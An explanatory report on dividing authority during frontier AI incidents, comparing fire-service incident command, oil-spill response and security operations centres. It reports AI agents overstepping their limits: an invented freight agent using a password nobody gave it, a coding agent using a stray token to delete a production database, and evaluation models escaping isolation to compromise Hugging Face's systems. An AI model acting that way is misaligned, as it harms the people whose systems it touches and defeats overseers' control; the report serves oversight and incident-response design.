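# Dividing authority during a frontier AI deployment incident

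## The decisions an AI incident forces, and who could take them

Frontier AI models are the most capable general-purpose AI systems of their day. A few companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, train them and sell access to them. Many customers now run these models as agents, connecting them to email, databases or code and letting them carry out long tasks with little supervision. An AI incident is an event in which such a system causes or threatens serious harm, either in use or in a test that can affect the real world. It is often unclear who must then decide whether to stop the system, limit it, go back to an earlier version or warn outsiders.

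In an invented case, a freight company uses an agent to match invoices with deliveries overnight. The agent runs on a frontier model that the company accesses over the internet from the developer, the firm that trained it. At 2 a.m. on a Saturday, the developer's monitoring raises an alert that the agent is logging in to a payments database with an accountant's password, which apparently nobody gave it. The developer's on-call engineer, the only person awake whose job is to answer alerts, can see the logins but not the reason for them. The agent may have found the password in a shared file while looking for a missing invoice. An attacker may have planted instructions in one of the invoices. Or the alert may be false, because the accountant gave the agent the password on Friday and forgot to mention it.

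### Five decisions

The bluntest option is a halt, which stops a model, a service or a running task altogether. It requires the least information, because the engineer can stop the agent without knowing why it is using the password. She only needs to know that letting it continue is probably worse. The harm from a halt depends on how much she stops. If she ends this one task, the freight company loses a night's invoices. Ending the model's service to every customer is far more serious. O'Brien, Ee and Williams (2023) warn in *Deployment corrections*, a framework for restricting or withdrawing models after release, that a full shutdown can break customers' own applications and in some industries cause deaths. An operator can switch a model back on, but the interrupted work may be gone. When Anthropic withdrew its Claude Fable 5 model in June 2026, ServeTheHome's *Anthropic halts access to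 Fable 5 and Mythos 5* described a software project that stopped because the older Claude models were much less accurate at it.

Containment limits harm without stopping the system entirely. Here the engineer could block the agent's account or remove its database tool, and the freight company could cancel the password. They need to know where the harm is coming from, because an agent that has found one password may have found several. Containment is easy to undo (the company issues a new password), but it may be incomplete. O'Brien and colleagues describe a hypothetical incident in which a model hijacks other users' requests to gain computing power. An automatic limit cuts off everyone except a short list of essential customers, who still get unrelated answers to about 15% of their requests. Containment can also come too late. If someone has used a model to design a pathogen and the design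 is already circulating, disabling their account won't take it out of circulation.

A rollback replaces the current version of a model, or of its instructions, with an earlier one. The engineer has to believe that the new version introduced the fault, and the earlier version must still be available to run. Anthropic's *Claude in Microsoft Foundry*, a guide for customers who buy through Microsoft, lists eighteen Claude models, so there is usually an earlier version to return to, although Anthropic regularly retires older models. A developer can reverse a rollback by restoring the newer version.

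A rollback does not undo anything the agent has already done. *AIR* (2026), a paper on incident response for AI agents, notes that agents' side effects add up across steps and tools, which complicates both containment and recovery. A real case from April 2026 closely resembles the invented one. At PocketOS, a firm that sells software to car rental businesses, a coding agent running Claude Opus 4.6 hit a credential mismatch during a routine task and found an access token in an unrelated file, according to a report in the AI Incident Database (2026). It used the token to delete the company's production database. The deletion took nine seconds, by the founder's account in Tom's Hardware's *Claude-powered AI coding agent deletes entire company database in 9 seconds* (2026), and it also erased the backups, because the infrastructure provider kept them on the same volume. Switching to an older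 Claude model would not have restored the data. PocketOS eventually recovered it, according to The Verge's *PocketOS maker says an AI agent "deleted our production database"*, which cautions that parts of the story rest on the chatbot's own description of events.

Disclosure means telling affected parties, regulators, evaluators or the public. How much the developer needs to know first depends on the audience. To call the freight company, it only needs to know that the company's payments database is at risk, but to make a public statement, it needs some idea of who else is affected and how certain it is. A disclosure can be corrected later but not taken back. The developer also may not control the timing. Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, disclosed a break-in on 16 July 2026, and OpenAI did not find evidence that its own agents were responsible until 20 July, according to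 Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026).

The last decision is whether to restore the model to service. It needs the most information of the five: the cause, a fix, and evidence that the fix works and has not created a new fault. O'Brien and colleagues want a separate process for authorising it, ideally with outside testers, and a very high bar for any model that has shown it can produce a catastrophe. They cite the COVID-19 vaccine trials, in which either the company or an independent safety board could pause a trial after a participant fell ill, but AstraZeneca needed regulators in five countries to agree before it could resume one of its trials. An operator can halt a restored model again but cannot undo what it did in the meantime.

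### How the model reaches its users

A developer's power to withdraw a model depends on where the model runs. A model is a file of weights, the numbers that result from training, and whoever runs the file can restrict the model or shut it down. In the invented case, the developer runs it as a hosted service, keeping the weights on machines it controls while customers send requests through an app or a programming interface. The developer can therefore use every tool that O'Brien and colleagues list: blocking users, capping the number of requests, filtering outputs or removing features, forbidding particular uses, and shutting the model down.

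Cloud resellers complicate this. AWS (2026), Amazon's cloud business, began selling Claude Fable 5 through two services. Anthropic operates one of them, Claude Platform on AWS. The other, Amazon Bedrock, keeps customers' data inside AWS, and AWS's *Does Amazon Bedrock share input and output data with model providers* states that developers cannot access the accounts in which Bedrock runs their models. On Bedrock, AWS monitors for abuse. Under *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection*, it keeps traffic to Fable 5 for up to 30 days (with a temporary exemption for some customers), may have staff review what its classifiers flag, does not share the retained material with the developer, and can suspend a customer who breaks the terms. If the freight company had bought its model through Bedrock, the developer's engineer might not have been alerted that night.

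Withdrawal can depend on the reseller as well. On 12 June 2026 AWS said that Anthropic had asked it to revoke all users' access to two models, according to Reuters' *AWS- Anthropic Has Asked Us To Revoke Access To Claude Fable 5*. By contrast, Anthropic still operates the Claude service sold through Microsoft Foundry, even when it runs on Microsoft's infrastructure. A responder therefore has to know both which company made the sale and which product the customer bought.

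Some customers run a model on networks that the developer cannot enter. In April 2026 Anthropic told a US appeals court that it cannot manipulate Claude once the Pentagon has deployed it on classified military networks, according to Associated Press' *Anthropic seeks to debunk Pentagon's claims about its control over AI technology* (2026). Anthropic also said in the filing that it cannot see how Claude is used there and has no "kill switch", according to Axios' *Anthropic* (2026). Anthropic had a motive to stress this, because it was fighting the Pentagon's decision to label it a supply chain risk, and its lack of access would make it seem less of a risk.

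Developers have the least control over models whose weights can be downloaded. Once a developer publishes the weights, anyone can copy them, and the developer cannot recall those copies. O'Brien and colleagues leave such models out of their framework because the restrictions would be "largely unenforceable". The developer also cannot recall copies of weights that are leaked or stolen.

Internal use is at the other end. The developer controls the model, the machines and the task, and can stop without a customer's agreement. OpenAI paused training in the summer of 2026, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026).

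Internal tests force the same decisions as public releases, because they can also affect outsiders. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that in July 2026, models in an internal cybersecurity evaluation got around the controls meant to isolate them from the internet and compromised parts of Hugging Face's systems. The model mainly responsible was a research model that no customer could use. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic then searched roughly 141,000 transcripts of its own evaluations and found three such intrusions into real organisations' systems, and later a fourth. Responders to a test incident must decide whether to stop the run, which credentials to cancel, whom to tell and when to resume. Stopping a test should be easier than stopping a public service, since no paying customer is cut off. Even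 so, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), OpenAI's on-call staff investigated an alert on 27 June and judged that the evaluation did not need to stop.

### The candidates

*AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, calls for clearly defined authority to take disruptive actions during an incident, and for clear handoffs between the developer, the platform and the business that deploys the model. Nine parties could plausibly hold some of that authority. Titles and powers differ between companies, so the table shows the usual arrangement.

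| Who | What they know | What they control |
| --- | --- | --- |
| On-call engineer | What the alert and the logs show at that moment | Running tasks and, with the right permissions, the service |
| Security team | Signs of intrusion, and which systems the agent has reached | Accounts, credentials and network access |
| Safety team | How the model behaved in tests and what it could do at worst | The tests that a return to service depends on; otherwise mostly advice |
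| Chief executive | The company's promises, finances and legal exposure | Almost any decision inside the company, once awake and briefed |
| Board | What executives report to it | The chief executive's job, and the review afterwards |
| Cloud provider | Traffic on its own machines, some of it invisible to the developer | Customers' access and the hardware |
| Customer | What the agent was supposed to do and what its work touches | Its own agent, passwords and data, but not the model |
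| Outside evaluator | Test results and records, as far as its access goes | Its own findings, and sometimes the right to publish them |
| Regulator | What companies report, and sometimes intelligence they lack | Legal orders and penalties |

The decisive facts in the freight case are whether the accountant shared the password, which only the customer can find out, and whether the same model has taken credentials without permission elsewhere, which only the developer can check.

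### Ability, authority and accountability

Technical ability means being able to carry out a step, for instance by having access to the console that stops the agent. Formal authority is the right to decide on that step under company rules, a contract or the law. Accountability is having to answer for the decision and bear consequences if it was a bad one. Rosenbacke and colleagues similarly distinguish between technical control, which is whether anyone can stop a system, and institutional control, which is whether identifiable people have the information, authority, independence and time to decide that they should. They hold that explaining a decision is only answerability, and that it becomes accountability when the explanation can lead to a correction or a sanction.

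At 2 a.m., the engineer can stop the agent with one command, but if the company has reserved that decision for the chief executive, the authority belongs to someone who is asleep. The engineer may still be blamed for a wrong guess. O'Brien and colleagues imagine a similar night, when the chief executive and the head of security are both asleep. The leader of the security team consults a playbook and shuts the model down without further permission, which is possible only because the playbook already grants it. Toyota goes further by letting any worker on the production line pull the andon cord to stop the line, and nobody may punish the worker for it.

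Governments are mostly in the reverse position: they have authority but can't shut a model down themselves. On 12 June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and Anthropic itself then disabled both models for all its customers (Anthropic, *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, 2026). Some proposals would allow a shutdown at other layers, such as the data centre. Outside evaluators have neither the authority nor the means to shut a model down. Rosenbacke and colleagues observe that they can look and warn but cannot stop anything. A board typically becomes involved later, to provide accountability. OpenAI (2026), for example, reviewed the Hugging Face incident with oversight from its Safety and Security Committee.

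Formal authority can also fail in practice. Rosenbacke and colleagues treat the power to stop a system as an unproven claim if nobody has ever used or tested it, and they ask companies to name the person who holds that power. That test seems fair for the freight case too, because an engineer who has never stopped a customer's agent in a drill will probably hesitate the first time they have to do it in a real incident.

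### Speed and self-interest

These decisions are hard to assign well partly because they may fall due within minutes, or faster. No human could have stepped in during the nine seconds at PocketOS. OpenAI's newer monitoring is meant to raise an alert within 30 minutes of concerning activity and uses roughly 20% more computing power, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*. That would be quick enough for an intrusion that unfolds over days, but too slow to stop a single destructive command. The fastest harms can be stopped only by a decision made in advance, such as setting up an automatic block. O'Brien and colleagues favour automatic restrictions where a person would be too slow and the threat is well defined, with manual ones for whatever the thresholds miss. Investigation takes even longer. In their hypothetical incident, the trouble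 starts at 1 a.m. and the security team finishes its analysis by 5 a.m.

The other difficulty is that the party with the best information often has the most to lose by stopping. A developer that pulls its model risks revenue, reputation and lawsuits, and may lose customers to a less careful competitor. O'Brien and colleagues expect developers to become more reluctant to pull models as more products depend on each one. Microsoft withdrew its chatbot Tay after 16 hours and Meta withdrew its science model Galactica after three days, before much had been built on either. A regulator, or another party with less at stake, would usually know less about the system and hear about the trouble later, and the delay can cause harm.

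The freight company knows its payments database better than anyone and has the most to lose if the agent keeps running. That is a good reason to let customers stop their own agents at any hour without asking the developer.

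## The incident command system used by fire and disaster services

The first fire officer to reach a blaze, like the engineer at 2 a.m., has to act on partial information before anyone senior arrives, and other organisations may soon turn up with their own ideas. American fire and disaster services handle this with the incident command system (ICS), a standard way of dividing up an emergency response among people who may never have met.

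### From the 1970 fires to national doctrine

Over 13 days in 1970, wildfires in California killed 16 people, destroyed 700 structures and burned more than half a million acres. According to FIRESCOPE's *Some Highlights of the Evolution of the Incident Command System*, the agencies fighting them cooperated as well as they could but had trouble communicating and coordinating. The U.S. Forest Service's *Incident Command System* lists more faults from that period: too many people reported to one supervisor, agencies' radios were incompatible, the same word meant different things to different crews, and lines of authority were unclear. The Forest Service thought the worst problem was probably that nobody had clearly stated the response's goals.

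In 1971 Congress paid for Forest Service research into a better system. This led to FIRESCOPE, a programme that brought together federal, state and local fire agencies, and ICS was one of its products. The agencies began adapting ICS to other kinds of emergency in 1982. After a presidential directive in February 2003, the federal government built ICS into the National Incident Management System (NIMS), the common framework for all emergencies. The Department of the Interior's *Emergency Management Policy Bulletin 2026-01* (2026) confirms that the department is still legally required to use NIMS. A federal review council's proposals for reforming disaster management would keep the NIMS standards, according to NSDA's *FEMA Review Council releases report* (2026).

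### How a response is organised

One person, the incident commander, runs the response. The Federal Emergency Management Agency teaches the current doctrine in *Basic Incident Command System for Initial Response*, a course for people who may have to take charge early. The first responder to arrive must take command and work out what has happened, who is in danger and what help to call for. The commander does every job until she assigns it to someone else. About 95% of incidents need no more than a commander and a single crew or piece of equipment.

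In a larger incident, the commander appoints a command staff who report directly to her: a safety officer, a public information officer, and a liaison officer who deals with outside organisations. She can also open four sections. Operations does the work on the ground, planning tracks the situation and drafts the next plan, logistics finds people and supplies, and finance and administration handles costs and claims. Each responder reports to only one supervisor, and FEMA's guideline is about five subordinates per supervisor.

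The commander sets objectives for each operational period, often a shift of 12 or 24 hours. Saving lives takes priority, followed by stabilising the incident and then protecting property. In FEMA's training scenario, a tanker truck drives into a crowd at a county fair at about 5 p.m. and catches fire. One objective is to move the injured to medical staff by 5:30. The plan doesn't always have to be written down, but a written plan matters more once the response runs past one period or involves several agencies.

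Command passes only through a formal handover. The outgoing commander briefs the new one, face to face if possible, and everyone working on the incident learns when the change takes effect. A better-qualified person who arrives later does not automatically take over. She may assume command under her agency's rules, or leave the existing commander in place and watch. An AI company could benefit from the same rule when its chief executive joins an incident call already under way.

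Several organisations may have authority over the same incident. At the county fair, the fire engines come from the city and the ambulances from the county, and the sheriff may be investigating a crime. Such agencies can form a unified command, in which each supplies a commander and the group agrees on one set of objectives and one operations chief. The operations chief has full authority over tactics, so that crews don't receive conflicting orders. FEMA's *Resources for Senior Officials* (2019) stresses that no agency gives up its own legal authority or accountability by joining.

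Unified command worked in Mississippi after Hurricane Katrina in 2005, according to William Carwile's *Unified Command and the State-Federal Response to Hurricane Katrina in Mississippi*. State and federal officials made decisions jointly at every level. Carwile was FEMA's senior official in the state, so he was partly judging his own work, and even he left the roles of two senior federal posts unresolved. The obvious weakness of unified command is deadlock. If a developer and a cloud provider had to agree before shutting down a model, the harm could spread before they reached a decision.

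### Written authority, the power to stop, and public statements

An incident commander often ranks below the people whose resources she is using. Her authority comes either from her existing job or from a delegation, in which a senior official grants her specific powers for the incident. A fire chief usually needs no delegation for a building fire, but a commander needs one when the incident goes beyond her normal authority or jurisdiction. FEMA accepts a spoken delegation but prefers a written one, and notes that many agencies require a written delegation before anyone may take command. In a private company, the authority to delegate starts with the chief executive.

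The delegation sets out legal and financial limits, reporting duties, priorities and the plan for public information. FEMA's sample letter gives the commander "full authority and responsibility" within agency policy, and has a blank for naming someone to represent the senior official when that official is unavailable. A similar line in an AI company's letter would cover a chief executive who is asleep. The official who signs keeps ultimate responsibility, so a chief executive could not sign such a letter and then blame the engineer for using it.

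The safety officer advises the commander but, unusually for an adviser, can stop an unsafe act without first asking permission. According to *Safety Officer Complex*, from the National Wildfire Coordinating Group (NWCG), which sets standards for US wildfire agencies, she normally corrects hazards through the chain of command and steps in directly only when a situation is immediately dangerous. The federal workplace rule for hazardous-material emergencies gives the safety official more power. According to ISHN's *Emergency response module*, the official can override the commander and alter, suspend or end operations that put responders in imminent danger. Unlike the right to pull Toyota's andon cord, this power belongs to one appointed person.

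This power lets a fire safety officer protect people from dangers created by the response, for example by pulling a crew off a roof that is about to collapse. In the freight case, the closest equivalent would be forbidding engineers to reproduce the fault by running the agent again with live passwords. The power would not include halting the model, so a company that wants its safety officer to be able to do that as well must grant the authority separately.

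The public information officer gathers and checks facts, answers the press and tries to keep different agencies' statements consistent. The commander must approve every release of information about the incident, which prevents a spokesperson from announcing that a road is safe while crews are closing it. This rule also gives the commander control over both the response and the public account of it, which is a problem if the commander or their employer has something to hide.

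### Evidence on whether it works

Bigley and Roberts (2001), in *The Incident Command System*, tried to explain how such a bureaucratic system could cope with fast-changing emergencies. They developed their explanation from a study of one fire department's use of ICS rather than testing an existing theory. Three factors seemed to matter. First, the structure could change quickly. Commanders opened and closed positions, moved people between roles and let whoever had the relevant expertise make decisions, even when that person's formal rank stayed the same. Second, the department let firefighters improvise within limits. Third, its members worked constantly to maintain a shared picture of what was happening.

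The most useful finding for an AI company is probably that decisions passed to experts, since a junior engineer may understand a failing system better than any executive. But the study covers one department, whose members trained together and fought fires regularly. It doesn't compare their fires with similar ones run without ICS, so it offers possible reasons the system worked there but doesn't measure how much difference it made.

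In *A Critical Evaluation of the Incident Command System and NIMS*, Buck, Trainor and Aguirre (2006) studied nine disasters to which FEMA had sent urban search and rescue teams. They found ICS useful for a range of emergency tasks, but it worked best when the responders already belonged to a common community and the demands were routine for them. It did worse when a disaster brought in strangers and improvised groups. They concluded that the federal plan to use ICS as a comprehensive principle for managing disasters would probably not succeed as intended.

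Together, these findings suggest that much of what makes ICS work comes from training and familiarity, which an organisation chart can't supply. *The evolution of shortcomings in Incident Command System*, by contrast, criticises the system itself, arguing that successive revisions simplified the original wildfire version until important management functions withered. A developer, a cloud provider and a customer who meet for the first time during an AI incident are much closer to Buck and colleagues' difficult cases than to a practised fire department, so they will need to rehearse together to get the benefits of ICS.

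### Two people in charge of the Deepwater Horizon

On 20 April 2010, the crew of the Deepwater Horizon, a rig drilling for BP in the Gulf of Mexico, lost control of its well. Eleven workers died, and oil and gas flowed into the Gulf for 87 days. The official investigation (U.S. Coast Guard, 2011, vol. 1) found that two people shared command of the rig at different times. The offshore installation manager was in charge while the rig was connected to a well, and the master, the ship's captain, took over when it was moving between sites or in an emergency.

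A "clerical error" in the Marshall Islands, where the rig was registered, allowed this arrangement, according to the Los Angeles Times' *BP, contractors violated safety rules, U.S. inquiry finds* (2011). Command should have passed from the manager to the master when the explosions began, but it did not pass immediately. The master asked the manager for permission to trigger the emergency disconnect system, which was meant to seal the well and free the rig from it. The U.S. Coast Guard concluded that the confusion over command may have affected the decision to use the system.

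When the crew did try to disconnect, they failed. The Los Angeles Times reported that the force of the blowout had also buckled the drill pipe, putting it out of reach of the blades built to cut and seal it. A faster order therefore might not have saved the rig, and the case is better evidence of how a command arrangement breaks down than of how much harm the breakdown caused. Each man had a defined role, but the roles changed at the start of an emergency, and nobody formally declared the change. ICS avoids this by making the handover explicit, with a stated time.

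Senior visitors may have made the Deepwater Horizon accident worse. The crew did not sound the general alarm after two gas detectors went off, and the Coast Guard suggested that the presence of executives from BP and Transocean, the rig's owner, may have been the reason, according to gCaptain's *USCG Deepwater Horizon Investigation Report REVIEW*. A senior member of the drilling crew acknowledged that he would have been on the drill floor during key tests if he had not been giving the executives a tour.

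### What software companies changed

Software companies borrowed ICS to deal with outages. Google's *Site Reliability Engineering* (2016), its engineers' book on keeping services running, describes a version with four roles. An incident commander assigns the work and keeps every job she has not delegated. An operations lead carries out the technical response, and only the operations team may change the live system. A communications lead sends regular updates. A planning lead arranges handovers and records temporary changes so that someone can reverse them later.

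The rule about changing the live system came from experience with what the book calls freelancing, where a well-meaning engineer tries a fix without telling anyone and makes the outage worse. Under Google's other rules, the commander keeps a shared document of the incident's current state. At a handover, she tells the new commander explicitly that the job is now theirs, and stays until they confirm it. Engineers should declare an incident early, for instance when they need a second team, when customers can see the problem, or when an hour of concentrated work has not solved it. Google's later workbook also encourages them to limit the damage before they understand its cause, often by rolling back a recent release.

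All of this would suit an AI company, which already runs large online services and probably has people trained in something like it. But Google's version differs in two important ways. It has no safety officer, and it makes restoring service one of the first priorities, because in an ordinary outage the harm comes from the service being down. In an AI incident, keeping the service running may be what causes harm, so a team that has spent years learning to restore service as fast as possible could bring a dangerous model back too soon, even if everyone does their job well.

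### The freight case with roles assigned

Suppose the developer in the freight case has adopted ICS. Months earlier, its chief executive signed a delegation of authority to whichever incident commander is on duty. It allows the commander to halt any task, block any customer's agent, or roll a model back to an earlier version. She may also withdraw a model from all customers for up to 12 hours, after which the chief executive or a named deputy must decide whether to extend the withdrawal. She may warn affected customers immediately, but may not restore a halted model without test results from the safety team.

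At 2:05 a.m. the on-call engineer declares an incident and takes command. She blocks the freight company's agent and calls its emergency number. At 2:40 a search of the logs shows the same model using unexplained passwords at eleven other customers, so the incident is now more than she can manage alone. A trained duty manager joins the call, the engineer briefs him, and at 2:55 he announces that he has command. The engineer moves to operations, where her knowledge of the logs is most useful.

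| Role | Who takes it | Authority that night |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Incident commander | Duty manager, from 2:55 | Sets objectives and uses the powers in the delegation |
| Operations chief | The engineer who found the pattern | Chooses how to carry out the objectives; only her team changes live systems |
| Safety officer | Researcher from the safety team | Stops any dangerous step at once, and can halt the model because the delegation adds that power |
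| Liaison officer | Member of the security team | Contacts customers and cloud providers, but cannot give them orders |
| Public information officer | Communications manager | Drafts statements for the commander to approve |
| Planning chief | Second engineer | Keeps the log and prepares the evidence needed to restore the model |

The commander's first objective is to have every agent that has used an unexplained password blocked by 3:30, and the second is to reach all twelve customers by 4:00. At 3:10 an operations engineer proposes letting one agent keep running so the team can watch what it does next. The safety officer refuses because the agent is connected to a real payments database. The team runs a copy of the agent in an isolated test system instead.

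The freight company's head of security, who can cancel passwords and question the accountant, could also join a unified command. He and the duty manager would agree on objectives, while each kept control of his own systems. That would be reasonable with one customer, but reaching agreement with twelve would be very slow, so the commander would do better to communicate with most of them through the liaison officer.

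The chief executive joins at 5 a.m. and wants the model back in service before European customers notice. Under the rules, she can replace the incident commander, but she has to do it openly, and the planning chief records the time. If she leaves him in command, he can refuse to restore the model until the test results arrive.

### When the commander's employer caused the incident

Fire departments rarely start the fires they fight, but an AI developer may have trained the model, chosen its safeguards, released it early and ignored a warning, in which case it would be commanding the response to its own mistake. Every check in the example is also inside the company. The chief executive grants the commander's authority, the safety officer works for the commander, and the commander approves public statements.

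Oil spills raise the same difficulty. In the United States, a polluter normally takes part in the unified command because it has equipment and knowledge that the government lacks. A federal official keeps the authority to direct the cleanup. After the Deepwater Horizon sank, BP therefore helped run the response. For about a month the official estimate of the leak was 5,000 barrels a day, but government scientists later put the true rate at more than 50,000. Although the government had authority over the response, BP still had better information about the leak. In 2012 BP agreed to plead guilty to several crimes, including obstructing Congress by concealing how fast the oil was flowing.

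An AI developer would have a similar advantage, since it holds the logs, the test results and the model. Adding an outside evaluator to the command would not be enough, because unified command is designed for organisations with their own legal authority, which evaluators generally lack. Unified command also depends on the organisations knowing that they share an incident, and OpenAI did not yet know that when Hugging Face disclosed its break-in.

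A company can still reduce the conflict from within by choosing commanders who did not build or launch the model, and by giving the safety officer direct access to the board that the commander can't block. It can also set the conditions for restoring a model before a halt starts costing it money. FEMA says a delegation of authority should specify the conditions the commander must meet before handing over or releasing command, and a developer could include its restart conditions in the same document.

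## Security operations centres and advance permission to act

A security operations centre (SOC) is the team that watches an organisation's systems for attacks and responds to them. Many companies let a fairly junior SOC employee cut a colleague's computer off from the network at 2 a.m. without asking anyone. There are thousands of SOCs and no two have the same structure, according to *11 Strategies of a World-Class Cybersecurity Operations Center* (2022), a guide from the US non-profit research company MITRE. An AI company that wants its own engineers to act as quickly could copy a good deal from SOCs, but they developed to catch intruders, and an AI incident may not involve one.

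### From alert to recovery

The current US guidance is NIST's Special Publication 800-61 Revision 3, *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management* (Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues, 2025), which replaced the standards agency's 2012 handbook. It explains that incidents were relatively rare in 2012 and teams usually resolved them in a day or two, but recovery now often takes weeks or months. The new version omits detailed technical instructions, because they change too often, and concentrates on how to organise the work.

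Suppose a payroll clerk's account logs in at 1:10 a.m., for the first time from another country, and starts copying staff records. Software has filtered millions of routine events down to a list short enough for a person to read, and this login is on it. The SOC analyst begins with triage, checking whether the alert is real and how urgent it is. The clerk might, for example, be catching up on work while on holiday.

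If the analyst can't explain the login, she declares an incident and rates its severity. Nelson and colleagues suggest weighing how critical the system is, what has happened to its data, how far the attack has progressed and how hard recovery would be. They consider setting priorities perhaps the most critical decision in the process, and advise against handling incidents in the order they arrive. They distinguish escalation, which adds people or time, from elevation, which involves higher levels of management. Here the analyst escalates by calling a forensics specialist and elevates by waking the head of security.

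In the containment stage, the analyst blocks the account so that the attacker can't copy more records or reach other systems. In the eradication stage, the team removes whatever would let the attacker back in, such as malware or a second stolen account. Finally, the team restores the payroll server from a clean backup, tests it and reconnects it. In practice, the steps don't always run in this order. The *Cybersecurity Incident & Vulnerability Response Playbooks* (2021), which the US cybersecurity agency CISA wrote for federal civilian agencies, sends responders back to the analysis stage whenever they find new signs of compromise. It also recommends considering an independent test to confirm that normal operations have resumed.

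### Authority over other people's systems

SANS Institute's *Strategy 2*, a podcast episode on MITRE's guide, points out that a security operations centre (SOC) protects systems it does not own and may struggle to be effective without clear authority to act on them. A payroll server, for example, belongs to the payroll department.

Carnegie Mellon University's handbook for incident response teams, CMU/SEI (2003), describes three levels of authority and illustrates them with a newly announced software flaw that has a patch. A team with full authority can order everyone it serves to disconnect until they have installed the patch, and can disconnect anyone who refuses. A team with shared authority takes part in the decision and can press people to disconnect, but can't make them. A team with no authority can only pass on the warning and try to persuade people to disconnect. CMU/SEI also describes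 a less common level, indirect authority, in which the team can put pressure on the people it serves, as an internet provider can with its customers.

An AI developer could easily have all of these relationships at once. Its SOC might have full authority over the developer's test servers and share authority over a released model with the product team. It has no authority over the freight company's payments database, but because the developer can stop serving the model, it has considerable indirect authority over the freight company.

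MITRE recommends setting out a SOC's powers in a written charter signed by executives. Rakhmetov (2023) summarises the full chapter in *MITRE publication '11 Strategies for a World-Class SOC Centre'*, and lists blocking network connections, machines and accounts among those powers. He also reports a warning that several executives may give conflicting orders during an incident, so the chief executive should approve their roles beforehand. Appointing an incident commander solves much the same problem of conflicting orders.

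Rakhmetov also writes that merging the SOC with the team that keeps the network running can save money. But the network team's main goal is availability, and he advises against making either team subordinate to the other. An AI company should be similarly wary of putting the people who can halt a model under a manager whose bonus depends on uptime.

### What the analyst may do alone

A playbook sets out the steps for a particular kind of incident. It can also list pre-authorised actions, which a responder may take at once because someone with the authority approved the conditions for them in advance. Nelson and colleagues say the incident response policy should specify which roles may disconnect or shut down systems, and note that leadership may keep the decision to shut down or rebuild a critical service.

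The playbook below is invented for the payroll case. Most of its steps come from CISA, and its division of authority is one a cautious company might choose.

| Step | Who decides | Reason |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Block the clerk's account and end its sessions | Analyst | She loses a few hours' access, and the analyst can restore it in minutes |
| Isolate the clerk's laptop | Analyst | It affects one person and is easy to reverse |
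| Copy the server's disk as evidence | Analyst | Payroll staff can keep working |
| Disconnect the payroll server | Head of payroll, or the analyst if records are leaving and nobody answers within ten minutes | Staff may be paid late |
| Change the passwords that the payroll software uses | Head of payroll | A mistake could break the connection to the bank |
| Wipe and rebuild the server | Head of payroll, once the SOC has saved the evidence | Nobody can recover what the wipe destroys |
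| Return the server to service | Head of payroll, once the SOC has approved the test results | An attacker may still have a way in |

The fourth row matters most. With the ten-minute limit, the owner has a real say but can't block the response by being unavailable. Otherwise, an attacker could keep copying records while the head of payroll slept. The company would have to accept that an analyst will occasionally disconnect the server over a false alarm, and agree not to punish her for it.

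### Containment without a person

Software can contain a threat before an analyst opens the alert. Nelson and colleagues suggest that organisations consider letting their security tools quarantine malware, move a compromised computer to an isolated network, or stop an infected container (a packaged program that runs separately from others). They still want people to be able to choose containment steps themselves.

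Companies usually limit automatic containment to steps they can reverse, because alerts are often wrong. An analyst can release a quarantined file in seconds, but wiping the computer would destroy someone's work if the alarm was false and the investigators' evidence if it was genuine. NIST does not require this limit. Nelson and colleagues also suggest considering automation for some eradication steps. They count deleting malware and disabling breached accounts as eradication.

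Even a reversible step can do harm while it lasts. A hospital that automatically isolates a nurse's computer may delay a patient's treatment. Attackers can also exploit the automation. If five wrong passwords lock an account, for example, anyone with a staff list can lock out the finance department. One safeguard is to put a time limit on each measure, after which a person has to decide whether to keep it. Nelson and colleagues give the examples of an emergency workaround that must be removed within hours and a temporary one that may stay for two weeks.

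An organisation can also authorise an outside company to act for it. Nelson and colleagues mention internet and cloud providers that automatically block floods of traffic for a customer. They want the contract to spell out this authority, including whether the provider may immediately deactivate a service. The freight company could similarly agree with its AI developer that if the agent uses a password that isn't on an approved list, the developer may pause the agent for up to four hours while someone calls the customer.

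### How long detection and containment take

Time to detect runs from the start of the harmful activity until defenders recognise it. Time to contain runs from then until they stop it from spreading. IBM's 2025 study of breached organisations found that they took an average of 181 days to identify a data breach and another 60 to contain it.

Mandiant, Google's incident response business, reported a much shorter detection time, a median of 11 days for the intrusions it investigated in 2024. The figures differ partly because a few very long intrusions raise an average far more than a median, and partly because the two companies studied different victims. Neither figure is a good forecast for any one company, but both suggest that defenders often lose far more time before they notice an attack than while they wait for permission to stop it.

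Permission matters more when the SOC notices an attack early. CrowdStrike, a security company, found that criminal intruders in 2024 took an average of 48 minutes to move from the first machine they entered to another. The fastest took 51 seconds. An analyst who needs half an hour to reach the system's owner would have little time left in the average case and none in the fastest. An AI agent may not need that time, because its owner has often already connected it to the systems it could damage.

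### CrowdStrike's update of July 2024

CrowdStrike was also responsible for the best-known case of a fast withdrawal that left most of the repair work undone. Many SOCs use its Falcon software to detect and block attacks. Falcon works deep inside Windows, so a fault in it can crash the whole computer. CrowdStrike regularly sends it small files describing new attack techniques.

At 04:09 UTC on 19 July 2024, CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update file for its Falcon security software. The file made Falcon look for a 21st input when the software had supplied only 20. Falcon then read memory it should not have touched, and Windows crashed. CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes. Microsoft estimated that the file had by then crashed about 8.5 million devices, less than 1% of all Windows machines. Delta Air Lines alone cancelled about 7,000 flights over the following days.

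CrowdStrike contained the incident in 78 minutes by withdrawing the file, protecting computers that had not yet received it. On a computer that had already crashed, Falcon loaded the bad file again at each restart, usually crashing Windows before the correction could download. Someone had to start the machine in a recovery mode and delete the file, often by hand, and encrypted machines also needed a recovery key. About 99% of Falcon installations on Windows were back online by 29 July, roughly ten days after the incident began.

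Customers had in effect given CrowdStrike standing permission to change their machines at any time. They had good reason to, because a defence against a new attack is less useful if it arrives a week late. But even customers who had chosen to run an older version of Falcon received the faulty file, because that setting did not cover files of this kind. CrowdStrike later promised to release such files in stages and give customers more control over when they arrive.

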